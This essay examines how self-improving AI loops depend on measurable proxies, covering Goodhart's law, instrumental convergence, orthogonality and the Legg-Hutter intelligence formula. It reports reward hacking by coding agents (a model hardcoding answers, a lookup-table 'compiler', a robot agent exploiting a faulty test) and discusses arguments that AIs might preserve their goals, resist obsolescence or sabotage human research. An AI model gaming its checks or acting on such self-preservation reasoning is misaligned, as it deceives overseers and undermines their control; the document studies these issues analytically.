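# Measures of intelligence as optimisation targets: what a self-improving AI would pursue when no outside goal is given

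## Why a self-improving system needs a measure, and how measures fail

A self-improving AI system helps make a better version of itself by rewriting its own code, training on data it has produced, or running the experiments used to develop its successor. In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Jürgen Schmidhuber later formalised self-improvement in the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite helps. Parts of this idea are now ordinary engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 recent papers on such systems and defines self-improvement so that a version counts as "better" only according to some evaluator, meaning whatever produces the score.

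Usually the score stands in for something specific that people already want, such as fewer spam messages or faster code. A system that is only supposed to become more intelligent has no such specific aim. Nobody can measure intelligence directly, so the designer has to pick something a computer can calculate, such as how well the system predicts text, how many test questions it answers, or how confident it is in its own answers. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of their goal, which is what they really want, whether or not anyone can measure it.

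### The loop and its scoring step

Take a program that may edit its own code and that has 100 puzzles to solve. At present it solves 60. The self-improvement loop runs like this:

1. The program proposes an edit to its code.
2. The edited program attempts the 100 puzzles.
3. A scoring script counts the correct answers.
4. If the count is above 60, the edit stays; otherwise the old code comes back.
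5. The surviving version proposes the next edit.

Deciding whether to keep an edit means comparing two versions of the program, which requires a criterion. Suppose the designer removes the puzzles and just instructs the program to improve. The loop then either keeps every edit, and the code drifts at random, or keeps edits by some other rule, which is itself a measure. The rule only has to rank versions, because any consistent ranking can be turned into numbers. So a designer who leaves the goal blank still gives the loop a target, but without having thought about which one.

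Working versions of this loop are easy to find. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which a coding agent experiments overnight on the training code of a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes, and the agent keeps the change only if the result improves (Karpathy, 2026). *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that 700 experiments in two days yielded 20 useful changes, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Kahn notes that this is not quite self-improvement, since the agent tunes a different and much smaller model. The scoring step is the same in either case, though, and Karpathy thinks a swarm of agents could do this for any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate.

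### Three ways for a score to rise

Suppose an edit raises the puzzle program's score from 60 to 90. The edit may have improved the program's reasoning by introducing a smarter search, which would also help it solve new puzzles. Or it may have added a table with the answers to thirty of the test puzzles, in which case the program's performance on new puzzles would be unchanged.

The scoring script might also have a bug that marks some blank answers as correct, and the edit might make the program leave those answers blank. If the bug affected every puzzle, a program that did nothing would score 100. That would be a degenerate optimum, a state that scores very high on the proxy while achieving little or none of the goal. In each of these cases, the loop receives the same score, 90, and keeps the edit.

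A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, like the 100 puzzles. Designers usually guard against memorising with held-out data, which they keep out of training and use only for scoring. If the designer hides 20 of the 100 puzzles, a program that could solve 60% of them before memorising the other 80 will get all 80 of those right, but only about 12 of the 20 hidden ones.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports both genuine improvement and memorising on the same task. The task came from an app that checks people's recitation of the Quran. A program had to take a noisy transcript, identify the verses recited and split the text by verse. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each did three runs from the same blank file, keeping only changes that lowered an error score. An empty program scored 2.0. Claude's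 runs ended at 0.078 on average and Codex's at 0.007, a tenfold difference that came largely from memorising. Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers typed in as answers, while Claude's contained none. Two of the Codex runs scored better than the official answer key would have, because the key was inconsistent on two recordings.

The researchers then made four changes together. They added a held-out test set, told both agents about it, stopped showing the expected answers in failure reports, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorising stopped, but the effect of the held-out set can't be separated from that of the other changes. Codex's general method now performed better than Claude's, with an average error in finding and splitting verses of 0.085 on held-out recordings against 0.121. Three runs per agent are too few to rank the two products. But Codex,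 which had earlier reached a low error by cheating, could also write the stronger algorithm, and its original score could not be used to separate the effect of the cheating from that of the algorithm.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures this gap. It gives coding agents a specification and visible tests, then runs hidden tests that combine the same features in more realistic ways. It uses the difference in pass rates as its measure of cheating. One submission was a 2,900-line "compiler" that consisted of a lookup table of the test inputs.

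Held-out data do little to protect against a faulty scorer, because the same scorer also marks the held-out problems. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a faulty scorer in tests of a simulated kitchen robot, whose software a coding agent rewrote over 123 rounds. The test for whether the robot had reached its object accepted any position inside a sphere, and the agent's code began stopping the robot exactly on the sphere's surface. Changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed its target task of putting condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. Wang counts about two human repairs to the testing apparatus for every accepted change to the robot's skills. The robot's vision models also contributed to the failure, because they could find shelves but could not tell which was the top one, and the study was a single long run with no control.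 It provides decent evidence that agents exploit faulty scorers, but weaker evidence of how much harm this does.

### Goodhart's law

Economists met the same problem half a century ago. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) that by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most badly for the measures that the banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart proposed as a law that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" in order to control something. The Reserve Bank of Australia published the paper in its conference volume the following year. Goodhart had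 meant the line as a joke, based on a few observations and no theory. He remarks in Radix UK's *Big data* that he is better known for it than for hundreds of more serious articles.

The popular version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 article about the auditing of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is a stronger claim than Goodhart's, which is only that a regularity *tends* to collapse. His version allows for proxies that hold up under moderate pressure, and much engineering depends on such proxies.

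The American psychologist Donald Campbell had independently reached a similar law. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) argues that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In Campbell's example, once test scores become the aim of teaching, they measure pupils' knowledge less accurately, and the teaching gets worse as well. Goodhart's version leaves out this damage to the process, but it matters for a self-improving system because the system itself is what gets distorted.

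None of these laws explains why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Two of the everyday examples below come from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019).

- Regressional: an imperfect proxy is part goal and part noise, so whoever selects the highest scores also selects the luckiest errors. A basketball coach who drafts players on height alone gets a team that plays less well than its height promised.
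- Extremal: very high values of the proxy occur in unusual conditions, where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings stop being a guide to storm damage just when the damage is greatest.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal used to move together, but forcing the proxy up does not move the goal. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
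- Adversarial: someone with different aims manipulates the proxy once they know that it counts. In a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

In the puzzle program, the regressional mechanism is luck. If the program has a 60% chance on each puzzle, and fifty useless edits randomly change which ones it gets right, the best of the fifty will score about 71. Wang's robot was lucky in this way on an easier task, where most of its few successes came from a dropped object landing in the sink. Memorising answers and tampering with the scorer are mainly causal failures, because they raise the count without better reasoning.

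Demski and Garrabrant argue that the adversarial case can arise even when a program edits itself and no second party is involved, because a search through a rich enough space of programs is bound to find some that pursue aims of their own. They also think that the mechanisms appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation pressure grows, meaning as the system searches harder for high values of the proxy. If that is right, good behaviour under a weak search is poor evidence of good behaviour under a strong one. How far the proxy diverges from the goal also depends on the mathematical properties of the errors between them.

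### Scores made from rewards and probabilities

A reward is a number that a learning system receives for what it does, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that increases that number. If each solved puzzle is worth one point, the program above receives a reward of 60.

Other common measures come from prediction. Entropy is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely words has 2, and a certain outcome has 0. Entropy does not measure how well the distribution predicts what happens.

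Log-loss brings in what actually happened. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the word that really came next:

log-loss = average of −log₂ *p*(true next word)

A model that gives the true next word a probability of 1/4 loses 2 bits, and one that gives it 1/2 loses 1 bit. Log-loss is the average over all the words, so a model that loses 2 bits on one word and 1 bit on the next has a log-loss of 1.5 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the log-loss in bits, so a log-loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, equivalent to choosing at random among four words. Lower is better for both, but the unpredictability of the text sets a minimum. If the next word is equally likely to be any of four, no model can average less than 2 bits, and a model that gives equal probability to eight words, including those four, will lose 3. Karpathy's autoresearch uses log-loss in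 bits per byte of text, and in one overnight session the agent reduced it from 0.998 to 0.970.

Language models are trained on both kinds of score. They first learn to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in an enormous body of text, by adjusting their weights to reduce the log-loss. In reinforcement learning, they then write answers, and each answer receives a reward from an automatic check, a human rating or another model. Training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

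### Choosing, surviving and checking

Anyone who builds such a loop has three problems, which are easy to confuse because in each case a disappointing system gets a good score.

One problem is choosing the measure. A program might solve 100 puzzles by flawless reasoning and be no better at chemistry than before. The scoring would be correct, but the puzzles would be too narrow a proxy for intelligence. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) treats the search for metrics closer to the true goal as a task in its own right.

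The measure must also stay reliable while the system optimises it, and most of the engineering effort goes into this. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own prompts and procedures but may not change the code that scores it. An edit is accepted only if performance drops by no more than 0.03 on both the visible and the held-out tasks, an allowance for noise. If the score rises by more than 0.3, a human must review the edit first, presumably because so large a jump is more likely to be a fault than a real improvement. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) accounts for luck by measuring how much the score varies between random seeds when nothing else changes. It then re-runs the best candidates on fresh seeds and credits only gains that clearly exceed that variation. These precautions are sensible, but they protect whatever measure the designer chose,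 even a bad one.

To know whether the measure was right, the designer still needs a result in the world or a check of correctness that does not depend on the system. Chen and colleagues describe "frame lock-in", in which a loop makes steady progress and its evaluator scores it accurately, but its objective is no longer worth pursuing. The loop's own metrics all look good, so only someone outside it can notice the failure. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports a similar problem in a commercial system. Extra metrics, explanations of why each one mattered and human checks between runs all helped, but the agent never questioned the metric itself, which by design it could not change.

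At least one system has noticed its measure failing and corrected for it. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks with no human in the loop. Partway through, it detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while an external score stayed flat, and from then on it counted a suspiciously high internal score against a candidate. This impressive correction depended on having an external score for comparison. It is much less clear what the external score would be for a system whose only instruction is to become more intelligent.

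## What an AI would pursue if it were given no goal

An AI instructed only to improve can seem to have no goal, but people use "no goal" for three different situations. The AI may have no objective at all, so every result is as good as any other and it has no reason to improve itself. It may have a goal that is still unknown, either to the people watching it or to the AI itself, in which case it usually has a good reason to improve itself, up to a point. Or its only goal may be intelligence, because its designers installed that goal or because competition eliminated the systems that pursued anything else, and then it never has a reason to stop improving.

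### An AI with no objective

Decision theorists represent a goal by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. If the function gives every outcome a zero, then a plan to cure malaria, a plan to build a smarter AI and a plan to switch off all have an expected utility of zero. Giving every outcome a hundred instead changes nothing, because only differences between outcomes affect the choice.

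A program with a constant utility function will still do something. If it works down a list of actions and switches only when it finds a better one, it will always choose the first. If it breaks ties at random, it will act at random. A neural network will continue the behaviour it learned in earlier training. That behaviour might include self-improvement, but the constant utility function gives no reason to expect it.

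It can be hard to tell from outside whether a system has a goal. Armstrong's informal test, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. A tie-breaking rule can be enough for a system to pass this test. A self-editing program that always prefers the shorter of two equally good versions will keep shrinking from any starting point, so for practical purposes its goal is to be short.

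### Why an unknown goal favours intelligence

The usual reason for expecting an AI to improve itself comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that all advanced AI systems are likely to have certain "basic drives" unless something counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into two theses.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a mind could be very skilled in this sense and care only about the digits of pi. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's present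 final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An observer can therefore predict something about an agent's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose an agent will later choose one of *k* options. Their values under its goal are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that all *k* values lie below some number *x* is *x*ᵏ, so the best of them is worth on average

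∫₀¹ (1 − *x*ᵏ) d*x* = *k*/(*k* + 1)

If the value of each option is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that picks the best one can expect a value of 0.5 with one option, about 0.67 with two, and 0.9 with nine. This calculation doesn't require knowing the agent's goal. Money, computing power and free time all give the agent more options.

Options are useful only to an agent intelligent enough to work out which is best. An agent that picks blindly among the nine gets 0.5 on average, the same as if it had only one. It also needs to know its goal by the time it chooses. If its utility function is constant, all nine options have the same value, and so would a tenth. The convergence argument therefore applies to an AI whose goal is unknown, but not to one that has no goal.

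Additional options also bring diminishing returns. A tenth option raises the average from 0.9 to about 0.909, so if each option added reduces the payoff by 0.01, the agent should stop at nine. Bostrom makes the same qualification about intelligence. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and information that could never change a decision has no value to it. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain.

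Bostrom thinks the incentive to become more intelligent could be very strong in one special case, where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, which would give it the power to shape the future. Even a modest goal may not limit an agent for which extra effort has no downside. After making exactly 32 paperclips, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count.

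Which abilities are worth improving still depends on the final goal and the situation. A chess player and a diplomat both gain from thinking better, but they would choose different improvements. An agent that knew nothing about its goal would have to spread its effort over abilities that might be useful, which would require estimating which goals were likely.

### Yudkowsky's interim goal

Bostrom's agent has a goal that outsiders may not know. In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, thought that an AI could start with no goal and work one out for itself. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions*, a mailing-list reply to Bostrom, set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

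1. Either some goal has real value or none does.
2. If none does, all choices are equally good, and this possibility cannot favour one choice over another.
3. The AI can therefore act as if some goal G has value, without knowing what G is or how likely it is to exist.
4. Thinking about a goal generally helps to achieve it, so the AI already has something worth doing, which is to think about G.

Let *p* be the probability that something matters, and let V(*a*) be the value of action *a* if it does. The expected value of *a* is *p* × V(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × 0. Since *p* multiplies the value of every action equally, it does not affect which action has the highest expected value.

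Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to people. He recalls in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008) that he thought the meaning of life was probably too hard a problem for humans, since they were still arguing about it, and that they should build a superintelligence to solve it. If someone objected that it might wipe out humanity, he took them to be saying either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was right, in which case there was no reason not to build it.

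Yudkowsky's *Comparative AI disasters* (1999) added an engineering argument. It imagined two AIs that each redesign the code that handles their goals. One started with a fixed goal of maximising joy, which Yudkowsky attributed to Bostrom. Because no reasons were attached to that goal, the AI might take it for a leftover of bad programming and leave it out of the new design. The other AI had derived its goal from its knowledge, and could derive it again if the redesign destroyed it. Any self-editing system faces this difficulty, but an AI that can rebuild its goals from its knowledge will also build any mistakes in that knowledge into its goals.

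Fabulich (1999), another member of the list, soon objected in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that the main argument overlooked the possibility that a goal has value to one agent and to nobody else. An AI might gain by breaking Fabulich down for spare parts, but Fabulich would still be right to oppose building it. This kind of value also belongs in the expected-value calculation. If there is a 1% chance that some goal has objective value, and building the superintelligence is worth 10 in that case, Yudkowsky's calculation gives an expected value of 0.1 and favours building it. But if in the other 99% of cases the machine kills people who would rather live, and their preferences count for even −1, the total becomes −0.89.

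Yudkowsky began to change course in 2000 because of a similar thought. *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of his later essays, describes him wondering if some people, probably including Brian Atkins, who was paying for his research institute, might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. By September he wanted to give an AI default goals in case there turned out to be no "meaning of life", though he still held that it needed no initial goals to get started (*Re: Goals*, 2000). According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, this was at first only a contingency plan, and as late as 2002 he was not sure the original plan would have failed.

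In retrospect, Yudkowsky thinks he confused an argument that would compel any mind to act with what people mean by "right". Such an argument may not exist, and if it does, it may not favour anything people value. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligence could also find out exactly what is right and have no inclination to do it. The AI also had a goal from the start, which was to find out what matters and then do it. The designer supplied that goal and would also have had to specify what counts as finding out.

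### Intelligence as the only goal

A designer could directly give an AI the goal of intelligence, or something close to it, as with agents rewarded for gaining knowledge. The British philosopher Nick Land argues that AIs will end up with this goal whatever their designers intend. Omohundro treats survival, efficiency and resources as means, but Land regards them as the only ends that matter, because he thinks every final value nature has produced began as an exaggeration of something useful. He considers the drive to become more intelligent the greatest of these drives, and argues that an AI devoted to it will outcompete any AI held back by an outside goal.

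Land also argues that a mind ought to have what he calls the will-to-think. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he foresees the killing and opposes it now. Land's version of the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. The will-to-think is the desire to take it anyway. Land thinks that anyone who refuses is placing their present values above thought, and that any reasoned defence of that ranking would itself rely on thought. He also argues that a superior mind would be better at solving whatever problem Gandhi cares about.

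*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, restates the competitive side of Land's position more carefully. It accepts that intelligence does not imply human morality and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist. It disputes the further assumption that systems that learn, compete and modify themselves could plausibly end up with such goals. According to the post, goals that directly favour intelligence, keeping options open and a better model of the world are likely to have an advantage among these systems.

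The main reason is that a narrow goal is hard to maintain. A paperclip maximiser has to keep a coherent idea of a paperclip while its understanding of physics changes completely. It has to keep caring about paperclips after discovering that the goal was an accident of training, and reject changes that would make its motives more adaptable. It must also hold off rivals that have no such goal to maintain. Human history is offered as further evidence, since urges that evolved for gaining status and exploring the next valley have led to category theory and space rockets. On this view, goals become more general as cognition grows.

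One objection is that an AI with a stupid goal might still win early and prevent any further competition. The post calls this the real crux, and replies that holding on to power for ever is a hard intellectual problem, since the winner has to repair itself, control its descendants and anticipate threats it cannot fully model. The post also lists findings that would count against its thesis, such as increasingly capable models keeping their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, or agents optimising for intelligence routinely losing to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.

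### What the orthogonality thesis can answer

Armstrong defends a restricted form of the orthogonality thesis, because the unrestricted version is false. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient would not stay intelligent for long. So Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to use, and claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. Anyone who denies this must hold that there is some goal for which no efficient algorithm could exist, even if a whole society spent a million years and huge resources trying to design one.

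The LessWrong author does not deny the existence claim, and Armstrong explicitly does not try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely as an agent changes. The two positions are compatible, but the existence claim is not enough to determine what competition would select.

A better reply to Land and to the 2026 post is that an agent can pursue intelligence as hard as competition requires without valuing it for its own sake, and may even do better that way. In the earlier calculation, where each option acquired lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01, an agent that treats options as a means acquires nine and is left with 0.81. An agent that values options for their own sake might acquire 99, which would raise the value of its best option to 0.99 but lower its payoff by the same amount, leaving nothing. Selection would favour the first agent. The example assumes an environment that never changes,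 and the post argues in advance that the real contest is over which motives survive reflection and unfamiliar conditions. That may be so, but the post supports the claim with arguments and analogies rather than experiments.

Survival does not have to become an end in itself either. In *Re: Artilects & stuff* (1999), Yudkowsky asked an opponent what would be unstable about an AI that planned to survive just long enough to upload that opponent's mind to a computer and then commit suicide. Yudkowsky thought at the time that such goals were irrational, but someone who thinks all goals are equally rational has no obvious answer to his question.

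One commenter on the post doubted that selection favours intelligence at all, pointing out that ants are enormously successful because they are well adapted to their particular surroundings. If small programs can copy themselves with very few resources and take useful parts from one another, huge numbers of fast, simple agents might outcompete a few very clever ones. Someone replied that ants are not competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. They were right about ants, but they assumed that the contest is for control of the future, where intelligence presumably helps most.

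The will-to-think argument is weaker than the argument from competition. Using thought to reach a decision does not commit anyone to valuing thought above everything else. A person can, for example, think about whether to stay up thinking and decide to go to bed. Gandhi can therefore treat Land's pill as a gamble, weighing what a more intelligent Gandhi might do for peace against the chance that he would no longer care about peace.

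### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

An AI deciding whether to upgrade itself faces much the same gamble. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. He argues that one of Bostrom's convergent aims, keeping one's present goals, gives an AI reason not to pursue another, becoming more intelligent. He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

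If training rewards an AI for making paperclips, and the AI makes them by bending metal, it may come to value bending metal instead of paperclips. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Salib cites an experiment in which a program earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, and the program learned to collect every key. When the experimenters then gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest.

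If the metal-bending AI trains a more capable successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting paperclips is faster than bending them, and come to value casting. It would score higher on the original reward because it makes more paperclips. But it would also be a powerful rival for the world's metal, so the first AI would have done better not to create it.

Whether an AI would act on this depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six orders and thinks the abilities will most likely appear in order of difficulty, with recognition first and alignment last. An AI of roughly human ability would then see the risk and pause until it could build a successor safely. He predicts that AI progress will plateau at about the human level, "at least if AIs have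 their way". He also thinks AIs might cooperate to prevent self-improvement, perhaps by showing one another their code, and might sabotage human research.

Salib acknowledges several ways around the obstacle. An AI could make exact copies of itself or move to faster hardware, which would carry less risk of changing its goals, though still some. Humans may also keep building more capable systems regardless.

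The size of the possible gain matters more than Salib's account suggests. Let *q* be the chance that an improved successor keeps the AI's goals, and assume that a disloyal successor achieves nothing of value. An AI that maximises expected value should go ahead if

*q* > (what it can achieve now) / (what a loyal successor could achieve)

If improvement would take the AI from 0.5 to 0.9, it needs a *q* of at least 0.56, and Salib's caution makes sense. If it values every paperclip equally and could go from a thousand to a million, a chance of just over one in a thousand is enough. An AI should therefore accept a low chance of success in Bostrom's special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could gain a decisive advantage. Salib notes that people tend to stop running obsolete models, and presents this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. But an AI that expects to be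 obsolete soon also has less to lose by gambling on a successor.

The argument also depends on the AI having a particular goal to protect. An AI with no objective has nothing to lose, and one devoted to intelligence in general would welcome a smarter successor, even one that replaced it. But if an AI's goal were to become more intelligent *itself*, a separate successor could compete with it for computing power. Salib expects self-centred goals like this to be the default, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself.

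There is little evidence for or against the prediction. Salib observed in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain the dangers of misaligned AI but did not appear to be very good at machine-learning research. Since then, coding agents such as the one in Karpathy's autoresearch have made useful improvements to AI training code, so AI could explain the risk before it could do at least some of the research. But those agents did the work because someone asked them to, and Salib excludes tools that have no model of their own goals, so their willingness is only weak evidence against his prediction. Continued progress would not refute it either, since humans may be driving that progress. A more direct test would be to offer an agent upgrades with different risks of changing its goals and see whether it refuses the riskier ones more often.

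### More intelligent by what measure

In any such test, the experimenter would first have to decide what counts as an upgrade. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, note that intelligence has many competing definitions, but that AI researchers tend to converge on the ability to achieve goals in a wide variety of environments. This definition works well for comparing agents that already have goals, but it is circular as an instruction to an agent that has none. "Become better at achieving goals" does not specify which goals, in which environments, or how much each one counts.

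The weight given to each kind of task can change which version of a program scores higher. Suppose version A solves 90% of a set of mathematics problems and succeeds in 30% of a set of negotiations, while version B manages 60% and 80%. If the two sets count equally, B wins by 70 to 60, and a self-improvement loop would keep B. If mathematics counts three times as much as negotiation, A wins by 75 to 65, and the loop would keep A. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have proposed a formula that fixes such weights for all computable environments, but those weights are still a choice.

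The same difficulty affects the claim that competition selects for intelligence. The 2026 post groups intelligence with keeping options open and improving one's model of the world, but these can conflict. An irreversible experiment, for example, could teach an agent a lot but close off most of its options. One sympathetic commenter had trouble making the thesis concrete enough to bet on. If "intelligence" means whatever helps a system win, the winners will be intelligent by definition, and they may include the ants.

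One option is to let the AI decide what counts as intelligence. Yudkowsky, in *Re: purpose of AIs* (1999), wrote that the aim was to create something so much smarter than humans in every domain that it would be a better judge of its own intelligence than they were. This might be reasonable once such a machine existed. Until then, each version would judge its successor by its own limited standards and could pass on a mistaken idea of intelligence. Yudkowsky later counted the failure to define intelligence rigorously among the errors of that period.

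*Could Anything Be Right?* makes a related point about ethics. If everything about the word "right" is open, including how to find out what is right, then looking for what is right is no different from looking for what is "wakalixes", a nonsense word. "More intelligent" has the same problem when it is the only instruction, because it has no content until someone says how to measure it.

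## Formal definitions of intelligence as something to maximise

The best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence comes from Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. Their formula gives a weight to every goal and every environment a computer could simulate. Most later proposals are either attempts to fix it or reactions against it.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula scores an agent π like this:

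Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), added up over all computable environments μ

An agent is any rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment is a program that answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one. If they are biased, an intelligent agent should eventually notice and change its guess.

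*V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so none can dominate the others through very large rewards.

*K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1024 and an 11-bit one for 1/2048. The weights have to shrink because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not add up to a finite number. Halving them also builds in Occam's razor, so agents that expect simple patterns do well. People show the same preference when asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8. They answer 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

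The formula ranks familiar systems sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue excels in one fairly complex environment but fails in almost all the simpler ones, so it scores below a crude program that just remembers which action gave the most reward after each observation. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, weights each by 2^(−*K*), and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

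Nobody can calculate the score, however, because establishing *K* requires showing that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some of the shorter programs will still be running after any length of time, and no general method can tell whether they will ever produce anything. A search can lower its estimate of *K* by finding a shorter program, but it can't in general confirm that it has found the shortest one.

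Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern at all, which no finite set of tests can confirm. If they defined it by particular tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. This is a good reason to keep a definition separate from the tests for it. But a self-improvement loop has to run a test, so the system could learn to pass it without becoming more intelligent.

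The formula also does not remove the need for goals, since every environment comes with a reward. Suppose one program simulates a room and rewards the agent for switching a lamp on, while another simulates the same room but rewards switching it off. Both are in the sum with roughly equal weight, and an agent can do well in both only by finding out which lamp setting is rewarded. Legg and Hutter's formula is therefore a weighted average over all computable goals. An agent that ignored the reward and skilfully pursued some purpose of its own would score badly.

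### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter call the computer that runs the programs the reference machine, and a program that is short on one reference machine may be long on another. In the following example, two agents act in three environments, and two reference machines assign different weights to the environments.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
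|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Weight on machine X | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Weight on machine Y | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Agent A scores 0.525 to agent B's 0.45 on machine X, but 0.2625 to B's 0.6375 on machine Y. Each agent behaves the same way on both machines, but a loop choosing between them by score would keep A on X and B on Y.

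The usual defence is a theorem that switching machines changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. A fixed difference of 100 bits is negligible when measuring the complexity of a trillion-digit string. But in the intelligence formula it can change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and the sum depends mostly on short programs, where a fixed number of bits matters most.

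Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) shows how badly the choice of reference machine can distort scores. For any environment, such as noughts and crosses against a fixed opponent, one can build a reference machine on which the one-digit program "1" produces that environment and every other useful program must begin with ten zeros. The game then has a weight of 1/2, while all other environments together have less than 1/1000. A program that plays the game perfectly and can do nothing else scores at least 0.5, while a program that always loses the game but is brilliant at everything else scores less than 0.001.

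AIXI is guaranteed the top score only on the reference machine used to define it. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of AIXI's possible moves for the first *n* steps and gives no reward for any of them, but gives another agent full reward. If most of the reward comes early and a new reference machine gives this environment half the weight, the other agent can score higher than AIXI.

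*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) strengthened the case against AIXI, Hutter's own agent, by constructing reference machines on which it behaves absurdly. One such machine gives a very high weight to environments in which the agent never receives reward again if it departs from some arbitrary policy, such as doing nothing. AIXI will then do nothing, as long as it still expects a little reward for doing so. It never learns that the punishment is imaginary, because it would have to depart from the policy to find out. Leike and Hutter concluded that the intelligence score is entirely subjective, although AIXI might still serve as a gold standard relative to a chosen machine.

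Defenders can reply that nobody would choose such contrived machines. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could reorder agents, and suggested allowing only simple machines. They reported that the ranking of their simple example agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine, and expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor. That seems plausible for big differences, because an agent that does better than another in every environment that carries much weight will score higher on any reasonable machine.

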